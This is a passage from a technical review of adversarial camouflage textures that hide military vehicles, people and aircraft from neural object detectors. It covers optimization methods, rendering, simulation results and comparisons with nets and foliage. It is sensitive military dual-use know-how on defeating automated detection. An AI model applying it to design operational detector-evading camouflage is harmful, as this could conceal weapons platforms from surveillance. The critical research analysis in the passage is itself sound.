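where *x*ᵢ,ⱼ is the colour value in row *i* and column *j*. Its main practical purpose is to keep the pattern coarse enough to show up at a distance. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty slightly weakened their texture, by between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points of attack success. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite, and by a wide margin: without the penalty, success fell by 13 to 14 points. Liu and colleagues drew their car from up to 40 metres away, where fine detail is useless, which may explain part of the difference.

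The printability term usually measures how far the colour at each point of the texture is from the nearest colour in a list of printable ones. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines such a term with the detection and smoothness losses and a term for concealment. An army could replace the printer's colours in that list with its approved camouflage paints.

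### From clone networks to Gaussian splatting

The backward step requires a differentiable renderer, which can supply gradients. Unreal Engine, the game engine on which CARLA runs, produces convincing images but no gradients. *CAMOU* (2019) therefore used a clone network, trained to imitate the simulator and the detector together. The researchers alternated between training the clone and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) used no gradients and instead searched through mosaics of coloured blocks, which were enlarged and repeated over the car. Suryanto and colleagues argue that such indirect searches inevitably do worse than methods that use real gradients.

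Wang and colleagues gained that access by drawing the car with a differentiable renderer instead of the game engine. They could also optimize each part of the bodywork separately instead of repeating one tile. However, the rendered car looked less realistic. Suryanto and colleagues note that a car drawn separately and pasted into a scene lacks correct shadows and reflections, and its windscreen is not transparent.

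Suryanto's group, which included two researchers from South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, went back to the game engine's pictures and trained a network to predict how they would change with a new texture. They trained it on the engine's pictures of the same car under the same conditions in different flat colours. From a picture of the car in one colour, the network extracts four layers of numbers that describe the effects of light, shadow and material. It then combines these layers with the new colour by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Roughly, it learns that shade on a door darkens any paint by the same proportion and that a highlight adds white. The network supplies gradients, so the optimizer can adjust the texture as though the game engine were differentiable.

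This method uses a repeated tile, which makes the pattern easy to apply but harder to fit accurately. Li and colleagues object that laying the tile over a two-dimensional picture distorts the pattern on curved panels, and that nobody can unwrap the result into a flat sheet for printing. They make the same objection to ACTIVE, a later method from Suryanto's group. Li's renderer uses a UV map throughout, and the designer can vary the light sources and surface reflectivity. *RAUCA* (2024) also sought more accurate projection, and its renderer adds the scene's lighting and weather to the car.

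Lou and colleagues replace the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a model from photographs of a real object taken from several sides. The model consists of a large number of fuzzy ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. At a point *x*, an ellipsoid centred on *μ* has the strength

*g*(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

where the matrix Σ describes its size, shape and orientation. The strength is 1 at the centre and fades smoothly outwards. To draw a picture, the software projects every ellipsoid onto the image as a soft blob and blends the blobs according to their opacity. All these steps are differentiable and fast.

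In ordinary splatting, an ellipsoid's colour can depend on the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce highlights. But the optimizer can then give the vehicle a different pattern for each camera, which no paint can do. Lou and colleagues therefore separate the surface's own colour, its albedo, from its roughness, its metallic shine and the light that falls on it, and let the optimizer change only the albedo.

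### What the textures achieve in simulation

Wang and colleagues optimized their texture on 12,500 CARLA pictures and tested it on 3,000 others. They used YOLOv3 as the surrogate and tested the texture against four other detectors. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector correctly found the car, with an IoU of at least 0.5. The CAMOU figures come from an earlier paper that used the same test pictures.

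| Detector | Ordinary paint | CAMOU | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1% | 74.0% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 69.6% | 34.0% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 73.8% | 28.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 76.4% | 30.8% |

The texture was also printed and stuck on a toy car for a test with 144 photographs. Correct detections fell from 100% to 65% with YOLOv5 and from 89% to 24% with Faster R-CNN.

Wang and colleagues also tested the texture on a simulated car that was partly hidden, which bears more directly on added concealment. When at least 70% of the body was hidden, at the greatest distance in that test, YOLOv5 missed or mislabelled 79% of the textured cars it had detected in ordinary paint, so partial cover did not cancel the effect. But they tested no control pattern, and some of those cars might have gone undetected or been mislabelled under any unusual paint. Blocking part of the view completely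 is also different from draping a net over the vehicle.

Later groups got much weaker results from the FCA texture. Lou and colleagues compared it with newer textures in CARLA, using 4,320 pictures of each. The pictures covered six kinds of weather and lighting, distances of 5 to 20 metres, and camera angles from ground level to directly overhead. This table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, with YOLOv3 as the white-box detector. The average includes YOLOv3 and five detectors not used in the optimization.

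| Texture | AP, YOLOv3 | AP, average of six detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| FCA | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DTA | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| RAUCA | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.07 |

FCA barely affected even YOLOv3, the detector Wang and colleagues optimized it against. R-PGA reduced the average AP to 0.07, about a ninth of its original value. The average rose to 0.13 when Lou and colleagues removed the separation of colour and light, and to 0.10 when they stopped favouring difficult views. For a fair comparison, they built their splatting model from CARLA images, so these figures do not show whether a model made from photographs of a real vehicle works better. YOLOv3 also did poorly on the car in ordinary paint, which suggests that many of the views were already hard.

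Liu and colleagues report success rates instead of AP, counting an attack as successful when the detector's confidence falls below 50%. They optimized one texture against four dissimilar detectors together and tested it at CARLA locations not used in the optimization. The texture succeeded in 77% of cases against those four detectors. Against detectors not used in the optimization, it succeeded in 82% of cases for convolutional networks and 80% for transformers. Textures rarely do better against detectors they were not optimized for. A possible reason for this result is that Liu and colleagues chose the original four for their differences, which makes them hard to fool together.

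The newest variation, which Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacks driving software that merges six camera views into an overhead map of the surroundings. They feed the network two versions of each scene, one with the camouflaged car and one with no car, and change the texture until the network's internal map looks similar in both. In simulation, this lowered AP on the white-box model from 0.618 to 0.191, compared with 0.564 for a loss based only on detection scores and 0.593 for the published FCA texture. The computation took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, and the group then tested the result on a full-size car.

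Each of these results comes from the people who designed the winning texture, and FCA's record suggests that such results shrink when others run the test. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tests the older textures more independently. It puts CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA on an Audi in a recent version of Unreal Engine and includes a car covered in random noise as a rough control. The next table shows the mAP of the detector, a transformer called DETR, in clear weather, first with a fixed camera in front of the car and then with three moving cameras.

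| Texture | Fixed, front | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

During the flyover and the close orbit, random noise lowered the score more than FCA did. RAUCA lowered it more than noise in every column, but only by about 0.1 in those two. With a fixed, elevated camera, noise alone cut the score from 1.00 to 0.10 at dusk and to zero at night. An unusual paint pattern can therefore produce much of the effect that seems to come from optimization. The comparison puts the published textures at somewhat of a disadvantage, since their designers had not optimized them for DETR and Phute and colleagues had to refit them to a different UV layout, but an army would face similar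 mismatches.

### What the simulation leaves out

Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, recording it with a sensor and deceiving the network. Simulation has to replace the middle two steps, and it reproduces only some of their effects.

Paint is one weak point because real surfaces reflect different amounts of light in different directions. The same printed colour can look dark from one side and washed out from another. Liu and colleagues model this effect with a reflectance function that depends on the directions of light and view, and Lou and colleagues use a similar one. But the conditions in Lou's objective cover only camera position and lighting, not mud, dust, scratches or rain on the paint.

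Pasting the pattern into a finished picture causes problems with shadows and edges. Phute and colleagues show that a position error of a few pixels can drastically change the pattern's appearance from one frame to the next, while a real texture would stay the same. They warn that this makes attacks look stronger than they are.

Before a picture reaches the detector, the camera also sharpens and compresses it, corrects its colours and brightens its dark tones. Phute and colleagues saw the effect of one such step in their own software. The same scene had different pixel values on Windows and Linux, because only Windows automatically applied the standard brightness conversion for screens. That conversion raises the pixel value of a grey that reflects 20% of the light from 20% to 48% of the maximum. A texture optimized on one system would therefore have quite different pixel values on the other.

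The texture cannot cover every part of a vehicle. Wang and colleagues left the glass, tyres and lights of their car unpainted. Liu and colleagues found that most earlier textures lost much of their effect in low side views, where more of the unpainted surface is visible. Lou and colleagues observed that three different methods failed at similar angles, which they attribute to the car's shape and uncovered parts. A tank's tracks and road wheels would probably cause the same problem.

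The simulated distances also look unrealistically short. Liu and colleagues used 5 to 40 metres, while observers in the Polish trial recognized the painted Humvee silhouette at 500 to 800 metres. A lens with 20 times the focal length can make a car at 400 metres appear as large as it would at 20, but the longer view passes through more haze and shimmering air. When Liu and colleagues moved from CARLA to a 1:18 scale model, the success rate fell by about ten points, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

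### Why the pattern does not match the landscape

The detection loss rewards any change to the texture that lowers the detection score, whether or not it makes the vehicle look more like the background. The same texture also has to work in many places. Liu and colleagues optimized theirs over 60 locations, and a pattern that blended into one of them would stand out in others.

Many different patterns can satisfy the objective. Wang and colleagues started the search from the car's original paint, random noise and a blank texture, and the attack succeeded against YOLOv5 in 85%, 88% and 90% of cases respectively. A designer therefore has some room to ask for more natural colours and shapes, which Li and colleagues do with their concealment term. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that edits a photograph so that the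 vehicle blends into its surroundings and also escapes the detector. But this method does not model the vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint, so it is of little use for deciding how to paint the sides that the photograph does not show.

The same freedom explains why a texture tends to fit the habits of one detector. Two networks can both recognize cars reliably and still depend on different details. Liu and colleagues measure this by comparing the gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ that two detectors produce for the same picture:

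similarity = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖).

A value of 1 means that the small texture change that best lowers the score is the same for both detectors, and −1 means that the best changes are opposite. At 0, a small step that lowers one detector's score has almost no effect on the other's. The value can also vary across the car, for example positive on the roof and negative on the doors. Optimizing against a single detector does nothing to exclude changes that work only on that detector. Even R-PGA, which cut YOLOv3's AP from 0.53 to 0.02, reduced the AP of GLIP, a larger model trained on both images and text, only from 0.94 to 0.67.

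## How well does conventional concealment already work against neural detectors?

Nets and branches already lower a neural detector's scores, and an adversarial texture has to improve on that baseline. At TNO, a Dutch research institute, Stein and colleagues measured the baseline most directly by testing a detector on photographs of camouflaged military vehicles.

### Foliage, nets and multispectral covers

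The researchers started with GroundingDINO, a detector already trained on several large collections of general images. They trained it further on 360 photographs of bare vehicles, 24 for each of 15 military types. For the test, they searched the web for camouflaged examples and found enough for seven types: the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle, and the Fennek light wheeled reconnaissance vehicle.

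The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Each score is the mean of three training runs.

| Test photographs | Images | Vehicle types | mAP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 7 | 86.6 | |
| All camouflage | 303 | 7 | 56.8 | −29.8 |
| Foliage | 93 | 7 | 54.1 | −32.5 |
| Netting | 141 | 7 | 60.4 | −26.2 |
| Multispectral | 69 | 4 | 75.4 | −11.2 |

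The score for all camouflage is not an average of the three rows below it, because the calculation ranks all boxes for one vehicle type together before averaging over types.

Stein and colleagues attribute the differences to shape. Branches and nets cover parts of the vehicle and break up its silhouette, so the detector loses the edges and contours it relies on. They think multispectral camouflage mainly changes the vehicle's surface and leaves its overall shape intact. If they are right, this is discouraging for adversarial textures, which also change only the surface. But multispectral covers were not designed to fool this network, so the 11-point fall is not an upper limit on what an optimized surface could achieve.

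The comparison between covering and surface change is imperfect. The multispectral photographs show only four of the seven vehicle types and include neither howitzer. If the detector labels a Leopard 2 as a PzH 2000, mAP, as usually computed, counts the false alarm against the PzH 2000, which the multispectral score leaves out. Multispectral covers also hide some of the vehicle's shape, so Stein and colleagues adjusted the software to partly obscure the wheels and barrel when they generated artificial examples. Colour photographs don't record a cover's thermal or radar properties, so the least effective cover in this test could still be the best of the three against a thermal camera.

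### Close-ups of similar vehicles

The 29.8-point drop probably reflects confusion between similar vehicle types more than missed vehicles, because most of the test photographs are close-ups. A detector that labels a Leopard 2 under camouflage netting as an M1A2 loses points, but an analyst would still see a box around a tank.

Imprecise boxes may account for another part of the fall, because a net hides the edges of the hull and makes the box harder to place. At the stricter IoU thresholds, a slightly misplaced box can count as an error even when the detector has found the vehicle and named it correctly. Stein and colleagues do not report a miss rate, so we cannot tell from their figures how many vehicles the detector missed entirely.

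Stein and colleagues also had no real photographs of the same vehicle with and without camouflage, so differences in background, distance and viewing angle between the bare and camouflaged sets may have contributed to the fall. They acknowledge that the camouflaged set is small and uneven, and that other detectors might respond differently.

### Training the detector on imitation camouflage

An enemy who expects nets can train a detector to find vehicles under them. Stein and colleagues tried this without using any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles in the training set. They gave their pictures of bare vehicles to Qwen Image Edit, a model that edits images from written instructions, and asked it to add camouflage without changing the vehicle or the scene. The camouflage included foliage, such as branches, hay and moss, and netting, such as tarpaulin and hessian. They produced 1,080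 edited pictures, three times the number of originals, and repeated the originals until the edited pictures made up a quarter of the training set.

They did the same with a second editing model, Flux.2. As a cruder comparison, they also drew black bars across 20% to 40% of each picture, which hide parts of the vehicle but look nothing like camouflage. In another version, they first trained Qwen on a few real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

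| Added to the training set | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| Black bars | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| Camouflage by Flux | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| Camouflage by Qwen | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| Camouflage by Qwen after extra training | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 |

Qwen's pictures raised the overall score from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost. The detector did not get worse at recognizing bare vehicles, on which it scored 87.7.

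The black bars help separate the effect of covering a vehicle from the effect of the covering's appearance. For netting, the bars produced 8.1 of the 14.4 points gained with Qwen's pictures, so practice with partly hidden vehicles accounted for much of the benefit. For foliage, they produced only 4.5 of 20.1 points. Branches therefore seem to hinder detection both by hiding the vehicle's outline and by how they look.

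Qwen's first attempts at multispectral camouflage were unrealistic, and a detector trained on them did worse on real multispectral camouflage than one trained without any camouflage. Stein and colleagues then collected 14 photographs of vehicles under multispectral covers, used Qwen to remove the covers, and trained it on the resulting pairs to add them back. The detector's score on real multispectral camouflage rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited pictures made up half of the training set, although its overall score then fell to 64.9. An unfamiliar cover may therefore protect a vehicle from a detector only until the enemy has a handful of pictures of it.

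The overall score of 69.9 is probably somewhat inflated, because Stein and colleagues highlight the mixture with a quarter of edited pictures for doing best on the test photographs. When Qwen's edited pictures made up half or three-quarters of the mixture, the scores were 61.5 and 63.8. But they also selected the final version of each detector by its performance on bare vehicles, which may have lowered the retrained detectors' scores.

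According to Saab's *Deception report*, Schwegmann has warned that AI is shifting the advantage from camouflage back to sensors. The retraining result only partly supports him, because camouflage still reduced the retrained detector's performance by 17.8 points, well over half of the original loss. That detector is also the fairer test of an adversarial texture, since an army searching for netted vehicles has good reason to train its detector on them.

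### Small targets seen from a drone

In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, a group from Fuzhou University in China ran a test closer to a search. They flew a drone with three kinds of camera over camouflaged scale models of tanks, missile vehicles and a jeep in woodland, grassland, suburbs and towns. One camera measured polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which can distinguish artificial surfaces from vegetation. Another recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, and the third recorded heat.

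The average target of each type filled 0.014% to 0.031% of the polarization camera's picture, equivalent to a square about 26 to 39 pixels on a side. The group trained a separate YOLOv5 detector for each camera on four-fifths of the 3,726 image sets and tested it on the rest. Software then combined the three detectors' results, accepting a target if at least two detectors marked the same place or a single detector was more than 75% confident.

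| Camera | Targets found (recall) | Correct boxes (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 61.6% | 91.7% |
| Red and near infrared | 58.6% | 92.3% |
| Thermal | 52.2% | 87.3% |
| All three combined | 70.4% | 89.9% |

Even detectors trained on this camouflage missed 38% to 48% of the targets with one camera, and 30% with all three. Combining the cameras helped because they failed in different places. In one scene, the thermal detector missed a metal tank, which the group attributes to metal's low emissivity, and the near-infrared detector mistook vegetation for a plastic missile vehicle.

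These miss rates bear more directly on concealment than Stein's mAP scores. However, some of the misses must be due to the targets' small size, and the group had no uncamouflaged models for comparison, so nobody can say how many. Small scale models are also doubtful substitutes for real vehicles in the thermal images because they do not reproduce the heat of a large engine or a long exhaust.

*AI-Driven Adaptive Camouflage Pattern Generation for Helicopter Detection Evasion* (2026), from Yonsei University in South Korea, reports a far stronger effect, with patterns matched to the background cutting a YOLOv8 detector's mAP from 0.82 to 0.02 and its recall from 71% to 3%. The researchers had trained the detector on helicopters but did not optimize the patterns against it. They took the main colours of each background and had an image generator fill in the area around the aircraft.

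The software enlarged the detector's box around the helicopter by half, turned it into an ellipse with soft edges and blended a new texture into the picture, covering the helicopter's outline and some of its surroundings. It also produced a new pattern for every background. Real paint cannot extend past the aircraft or change with the background, so the experiment mostly shows that a detector cannot find a helicopter after software has painted over it in the image.

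### Can trials with people stand in for trials with detectors?

Researchers have traditionally tested camouflage on human observers, and work on neural networks has developed mostly separately from those tests. SPIE's *Target and Background Signatures XI* (2025), the proceedings of a conference on camouflage and detection, places papers on adversarial patches in one session and a paper on evaluating military camouflage in another. If the same vehicles were hard for both people and detectors to spot, tests on human observers would also indicate how well nets and paint work against neural networks.

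In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* (2025), Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues warn that image-recognition software can easily defeat traditional camouflage, but their Czech field trial did not test a neural detector. They asked 23 military students to look for mortars, decoys, ammunition crates and a netted vehicle 150 to 400 metres away. The students started with the naked eye and then used six other means of observation, including binoculars, a thermal scope and a drone flown by an operator "without automated data processing".

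Vitoul and colleagues report that natural camouflage reduced detection by up to 35% with most of the sensors, but they put each kind of camouflage on a different object at a different distance. The mortar covered with grass was 310 metres away, while the uncovered one of the same calibre was 250 metres away with a soldier kneeling beside it. Distance and the visible soldier may explain part of the difference.

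Vitoul and colleagues' findings about sensors are also inconsistent. They conclude that the thermal scope and a device with both optical and thermal channels were the most effective. But in their comparison, the naked eye had the highest detection rate, at 92%, while the thermal scope reached 70%, ahead of only the drone. The trial took place on one clear February day with little vegetation, and they call it a pilot study. Even for human observers, it gives only a rough idea of how much the camouflage helped.

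Results from better human trials also might not apply to neural networks. In *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, Schwegmann (2022) argued that the features that make an object stand out to a person do not carry over to AI. He proposed testing camouflage against both and looking for the best compromise.

Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, found more agreement than his argument suggests, at least for camouflaged people. They pasted a man into photographs of a town and of open, sandy country with bushes, at many positions and sizes. The man's suit had either a single colour or an irregular pattern of large and small patches, in colours taken from one of the two scenes. YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, then gave each picture a confidence score for containing a person.

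Six people looked at 64 of the pictures, four times each. They pressed a key as soon as they found the man, which gave a search time. They then started with their gaze far from him and moved it closer until they could just recognize him out of the corner of the eye. The greater the distance between their gaze and the man at that point, the higher his conspicuity.

Van der Burg and colleagues compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pictures in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The detector's confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with conspicuity and −0.65 with search time, so people tended to take longer to find the men for whom its confidence was lower. The two human measures had a correlation of −0.84 with each other, so the detector's confidence correlated with them almost as strongly as they did with each other.

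Ordinary camouflage principles also worked against the detector. Its average confidence was 0.63 when the suit's colours came from the scene behind it and 0.77 when they came from the other scene. Average confidence was 0.55 for the patterned suits and 0.85 for the plain ones. The detector was also less confident about more distant figures, which showed less detail.

The agreement was weaker in real footage of a person in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest. Across 14 frames, the detector's confidence scores had a correlation of 0.58 with conspicuity and −0.30 with search time, though the search-time correlation was not statistically significant. Observers always found the person within about three-quarters of a second, so there was little difficulty for the detector to predict. Two of the six observers had co-written the paper, and the experiments did not include vehicles.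 The comparison also used almost no detection threshold, so a similar ranking does not mean that people and an operational detector would miss the same targets.

The detector's results differed most clearly from people's at close range. In the town, the detector became more confident about the patterned suit in bushland colours, which had strong contrasts between light and dark, as the man moved farther away. The opposite happened with most of the other suits. People, however, found suits in bushland colours faster than suits in town colours in the town scenes, 860 milliseconds against 935, and recognized them from farther out in their field of view.

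Van der Burg and colleagues think the pattern's strong contrasts made an arm or another part of the body seem to be missing. A person can recognize somebody from a few visible parts, but this network apparently needed most of the body to be visible. At a greater distance, the patches blurred together and the patterned suit affected the detector much as a plain one did. The researchers had made the pattern from random noise and the colours of a photograph, without optimizing it to fool YOLO.

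## Does optimization add anything to an ordinary camouflage pattern?

Many bold patterns can confuse a detector without being optimized, so comparing an adversarial texture only with plain paint can overstate what optimization adds. In experiments with a fairer comparison, optimization usually makes the pattern more effective, often much more, as long as the detector has a clear view of it. It is unknown whether any of that gain remains under a camouflage net.

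### Why plain paint is the wrong comparison

Detectors learn from photographs in which most vehicles have plain paint. A strange pattern makes a vehicle look unlike those examples, so the detector's confidence may fall even if nobody designed the pattern to lower it. A control pattern in the same colours, but without the optimization, splits the total fall in AP into two parts:

AP(plain) − AP(adversarial) = [AP(plain) − AP(control)] + [AP(control) − AP(adversarial)].

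The first bracket is the effect of repainting the vehicle in any pattern of that kind, and the second is the gain from optimization. For a fair comparison, the optimized and random patterns should also have patches of about the same size, because fine patterns blur sooner. The experiment needs several random layouts, since any one of them may be unusually easy or hard to detect.

Early military work did not always include such a control. Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, trained one network to tell military ships from civilian ones and a second to generate patterns that would confuse the first. The patterns were very effective against the first network. That network only classified ships, so the result is about misidentification, not whether a ship escapes notice.

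A year later, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues digitally placed adversarial patches on aircraft seen from above and compared them with patches of random noise (*Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, 2020). They used YOLOv2's detections in the unaltered images as the correct answers, so the detector's AP without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Patch | AP, noise | AP, adversarial | Gain from optimization |
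|---|---|---|---|
| Large (20% of the box's width and height) | 52.6 | 5.6 | 47.0 |
| Small (10%) | 94.0 | 37.8 | 56.2 |
| Small, less colourful | 94.3 | 77.4 | 16.9 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 | 15.7 |

The large patch hid the aircraft best, but noise alone produced half of its effect. Optimization accounted for most of the small patch's effect. Muted colours cut the gain by more than two-thirds, which suggests that an adversarial texture in camouflage colours may work much less well. The noise was grey on average, so the gains in the table reflect both the layout and the vivid colours. Adhikari and colleagues likened the noise patches to a camouflage net and concluded that adversarial patches seemed more practical than nets, but they did not test a net.

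The gain from optimization can also depend on lighting and camera movement. Phute and colleagues optimized a new texture against DETR, the detector they had used to test older textures. With a fixed, elevated camera, the texture lowered the detector's score to zero in all nine kinds of weather and light. Random noise had no effect at clear noon, so optimization accounted for the whole drop there. At night, noise alone defeated the detector, and optimization added nothing. With moving cameras, the score for the optimized texture was 0.78 in the flyover, 0.76 in the close orbit and 0.95 in the wide orbit, and the texture hid the vehicle no better than noise did.

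### The same colours in a different layout

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a June 2026 paper from Fraunhofer IOSB, provides the cleanest control. The researchers fixed a camouflage palette and let the optimizer change only where the patches went. They used 256 seed points, each with a colour from the palette. In a Voronoi diagram, every point takes the colour of the nearest seed, which produces angular patches like those of military splinter camouflage.

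A strict nearest-seed rule would give the optimizer no gradients, because a point's colour would stay the same as a seed moved and then suddenly jump. The researchers therefore mixed the seed colours with weights

*wᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(−*dₖ*/*τ*),

where *dᵢ* is the distance to seed *i* and *τ* controls how sharp the borders are. They set *τ* to 0.001. If the pattern is one unit wide and the nearest seed is closer than the next by 0.005, or just over one pixel, its colour makes up 99.3% of the mixture. The borders stay sharp, but there is enough blending for the optimizer to work out which way to move each seed. It controls only 512 numbers, two coordinates per seed. An ordinary patch of 256 by 256 pixels would give it 196,608.

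The researchers chose five palettes at random from a camouflage generator. For each palette, they made three controls with the same colours and number of patches but random layouts. They then digitally replaced the clothes of computer-generated people with the patterns and ran YOLOv10b, the detector used in the optimization, on the images. In another test, they cut the people out and put them in front of new backgrounds. The AP values are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

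| Palette | Control | Optimized | Control, new backgrounds | Optimized, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Optimization made the largest difference with the Night 1 palette, where AP fell from 0.70 for random layouts to 0.26 for the optimized pattern. The optimized patterns for all palettes scored between 0.26 and 0.29 on the original backgrounds, so Night 1 shows the largest gain mainly because its random layouts lowered AP the least. Within each palette, scores for the random layouts varied by only a few hundredths, far less than the gap between them and the optimized pattern, so a lucky random layout is unlikely to explain the result.

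The scores on new backgrounds were higher for both kinds of pattern, probably because cutting the people out left a visible edge around them. Optimization still lowered AP by 0.35 to 0.51.

The effect was much smaller when the researchers pasted a patch over part of a person in ordinary photographs. All the controls scored 0.45, while the best pattern optimized as a pasted patch scored 0.39. A pattern optimized on clothing scored slightly lower as a pasted patch, at 0.38. Patterns optimized as pasted patches lowered AP on clothing by only 0.06 to 0.08. The researchers suggest that clothing provides more area for the pattern, and that the smaller set of photographs used to optimize the pasted patches offered less variety.

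Repainting an optimized layout in another palette largely removed the gain, and the patterns then performed about as well as random ones. An army would therefore need a separate optimization for each palette, such as green for Europe and tan for the desert. Changing a single colour weakened the pattern less, but lightening a very dark green almost to lime still raised AP by about 0.17. Fading and dust change several colours at once, and the researchers have not measured their effect.

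Patterns optimized on YOLOv10b also lowered AP on other YOLO models from v9 to v12, by about 0.37 on average compared with the control patterns. The average drop ranged from 0.18 for YOLOv9e to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. Some small models lost less because they already did worse on the control patterns. All of these detectors belong to one family, so the result doesn't establish how well the patterns would work on very different networks.

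The study supports the idea that optimization can improve a camouflage pattern even if the designer keeps its palette. But it tested patterns on people, not vehicles, and only digitally. It also reports no scores for people in plain clothes or in an army's existing pattern, so the total effect of wearing the optimized pattern is unknown. The researchers leave printing and colour calibration to later work.

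Tests with real clothes provide some evidence that optimization helps. In *AdvTiles* (2026), printed adversarial clothing worn by people defeated the person detector in more than 90% of cases at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect. Ordinary camouflage is a useful practical baseline, but it may also differ from the adversarial print in colour and patch size, so optimization may not explain the whole difference.

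### A military truck in ordinary camouflage

Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, made a similar comparison using a 3D model of the M923, a U.S. military truck, in Unreal Engine 5. The optimizer could change the bodywork and the canvas cover, but not the wheels, bumper or exhaust stacks, which armies don't usually paint. It lowered YOLOv8's confidence for all 80 object classes YOLOv8 detects, so a texture could not succeed just by getting the truck classified as, for example, a bus.

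Dimitriu and colleagues compared their texture with the truck's original single colour, a simple military camouflage pattern and random pixels. The test used 8,000 pictures from positions set aside for testing, with the camera 5 to 35 metres away. Their detection rate is the percentage of pictures in which the detector found the truck and labelled it "truck" or "car".

| Texture | YOLOv8 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DETR |
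|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 74.5 | 72.6 | 62.0 | 86.9 | 74.8 | 66.8 |
| Military camouflage | 82.4 | 73.8 | 65.6 | 82.3 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| Random pixels | 68.1 | 73.1 | 56.1 | 84.4 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| TACO | 1.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 55.1 | 32.5 |

Ordinary camouflage made the truck easier to find for every detector except Faster R-CNN. The detectors may have been trained on images of camouflaged army trucks and learned to associate the pattern with trucks. The camouflage also wasn't designed for the simulated scenes, so the result is weak evidence about how a pattern that matches its surroundings would perform.

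Against YOLOv8, the adversarial texture reduced detection from 82.4% with ordinary camouflage to 1.0%, too large a difference for an odd choice of colours to explain. But YOLOv8 was the detector used in the optimization, and the gain was much smaller against FCOS, which still found the truck in 55.1% of pictures, compared with 69.6% for random pixels. FCOS's AP fell much further, from 0.59 to 0.24, so AP alone would have considerably overstated how well the texture hid the truck.

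None of the three baselines is a proper control, because none has the TACO texture's colours. The random pixels are also much finer than TACO's smoothed patches, so from 35 metres away they would partly blend into grey while the larger patches stayed visible. The FCOS result might therefore be partly due to TACO's bolder colours and larger patches.

Dimitriu and colleagues set aside 17,000 pictures for the optimization, but one passage describes optimizing on the 8,000 unseen test pictures. This may be a slip. If not, the test pictures were not new to the optimizer, and the figures are too favourable, especially for YOLOv8.

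The search worked best when it began from a black texture, and less well when it began from the truck's existing paint. In some pictures, YOLOv8 missed the truck but reported nonexistent objects beside it. A false alarm a few metres away could be almost as bad for the truck's crew as a detection, but the objective did little to discourage these errors because it penalized a box only if more than 60% of its area lay on the truck.

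### What a practical pattern costs

Vivid, finely detailed textures are expensive to apply and leave little room for camouflage colours. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) measured how much less effective a texture becomes when designers make it more practical, in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, used images of civilian cars seen from almost directly above. Each pixel covered 12.5 centimetres of ground, so a 4.5-metre car was about 36 pixels long.

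They imposed three kinds of limits on the texture:

- **Resolution:** squares about 15 centimetres wide on the roof, which a crew could paint or apply as stickers.
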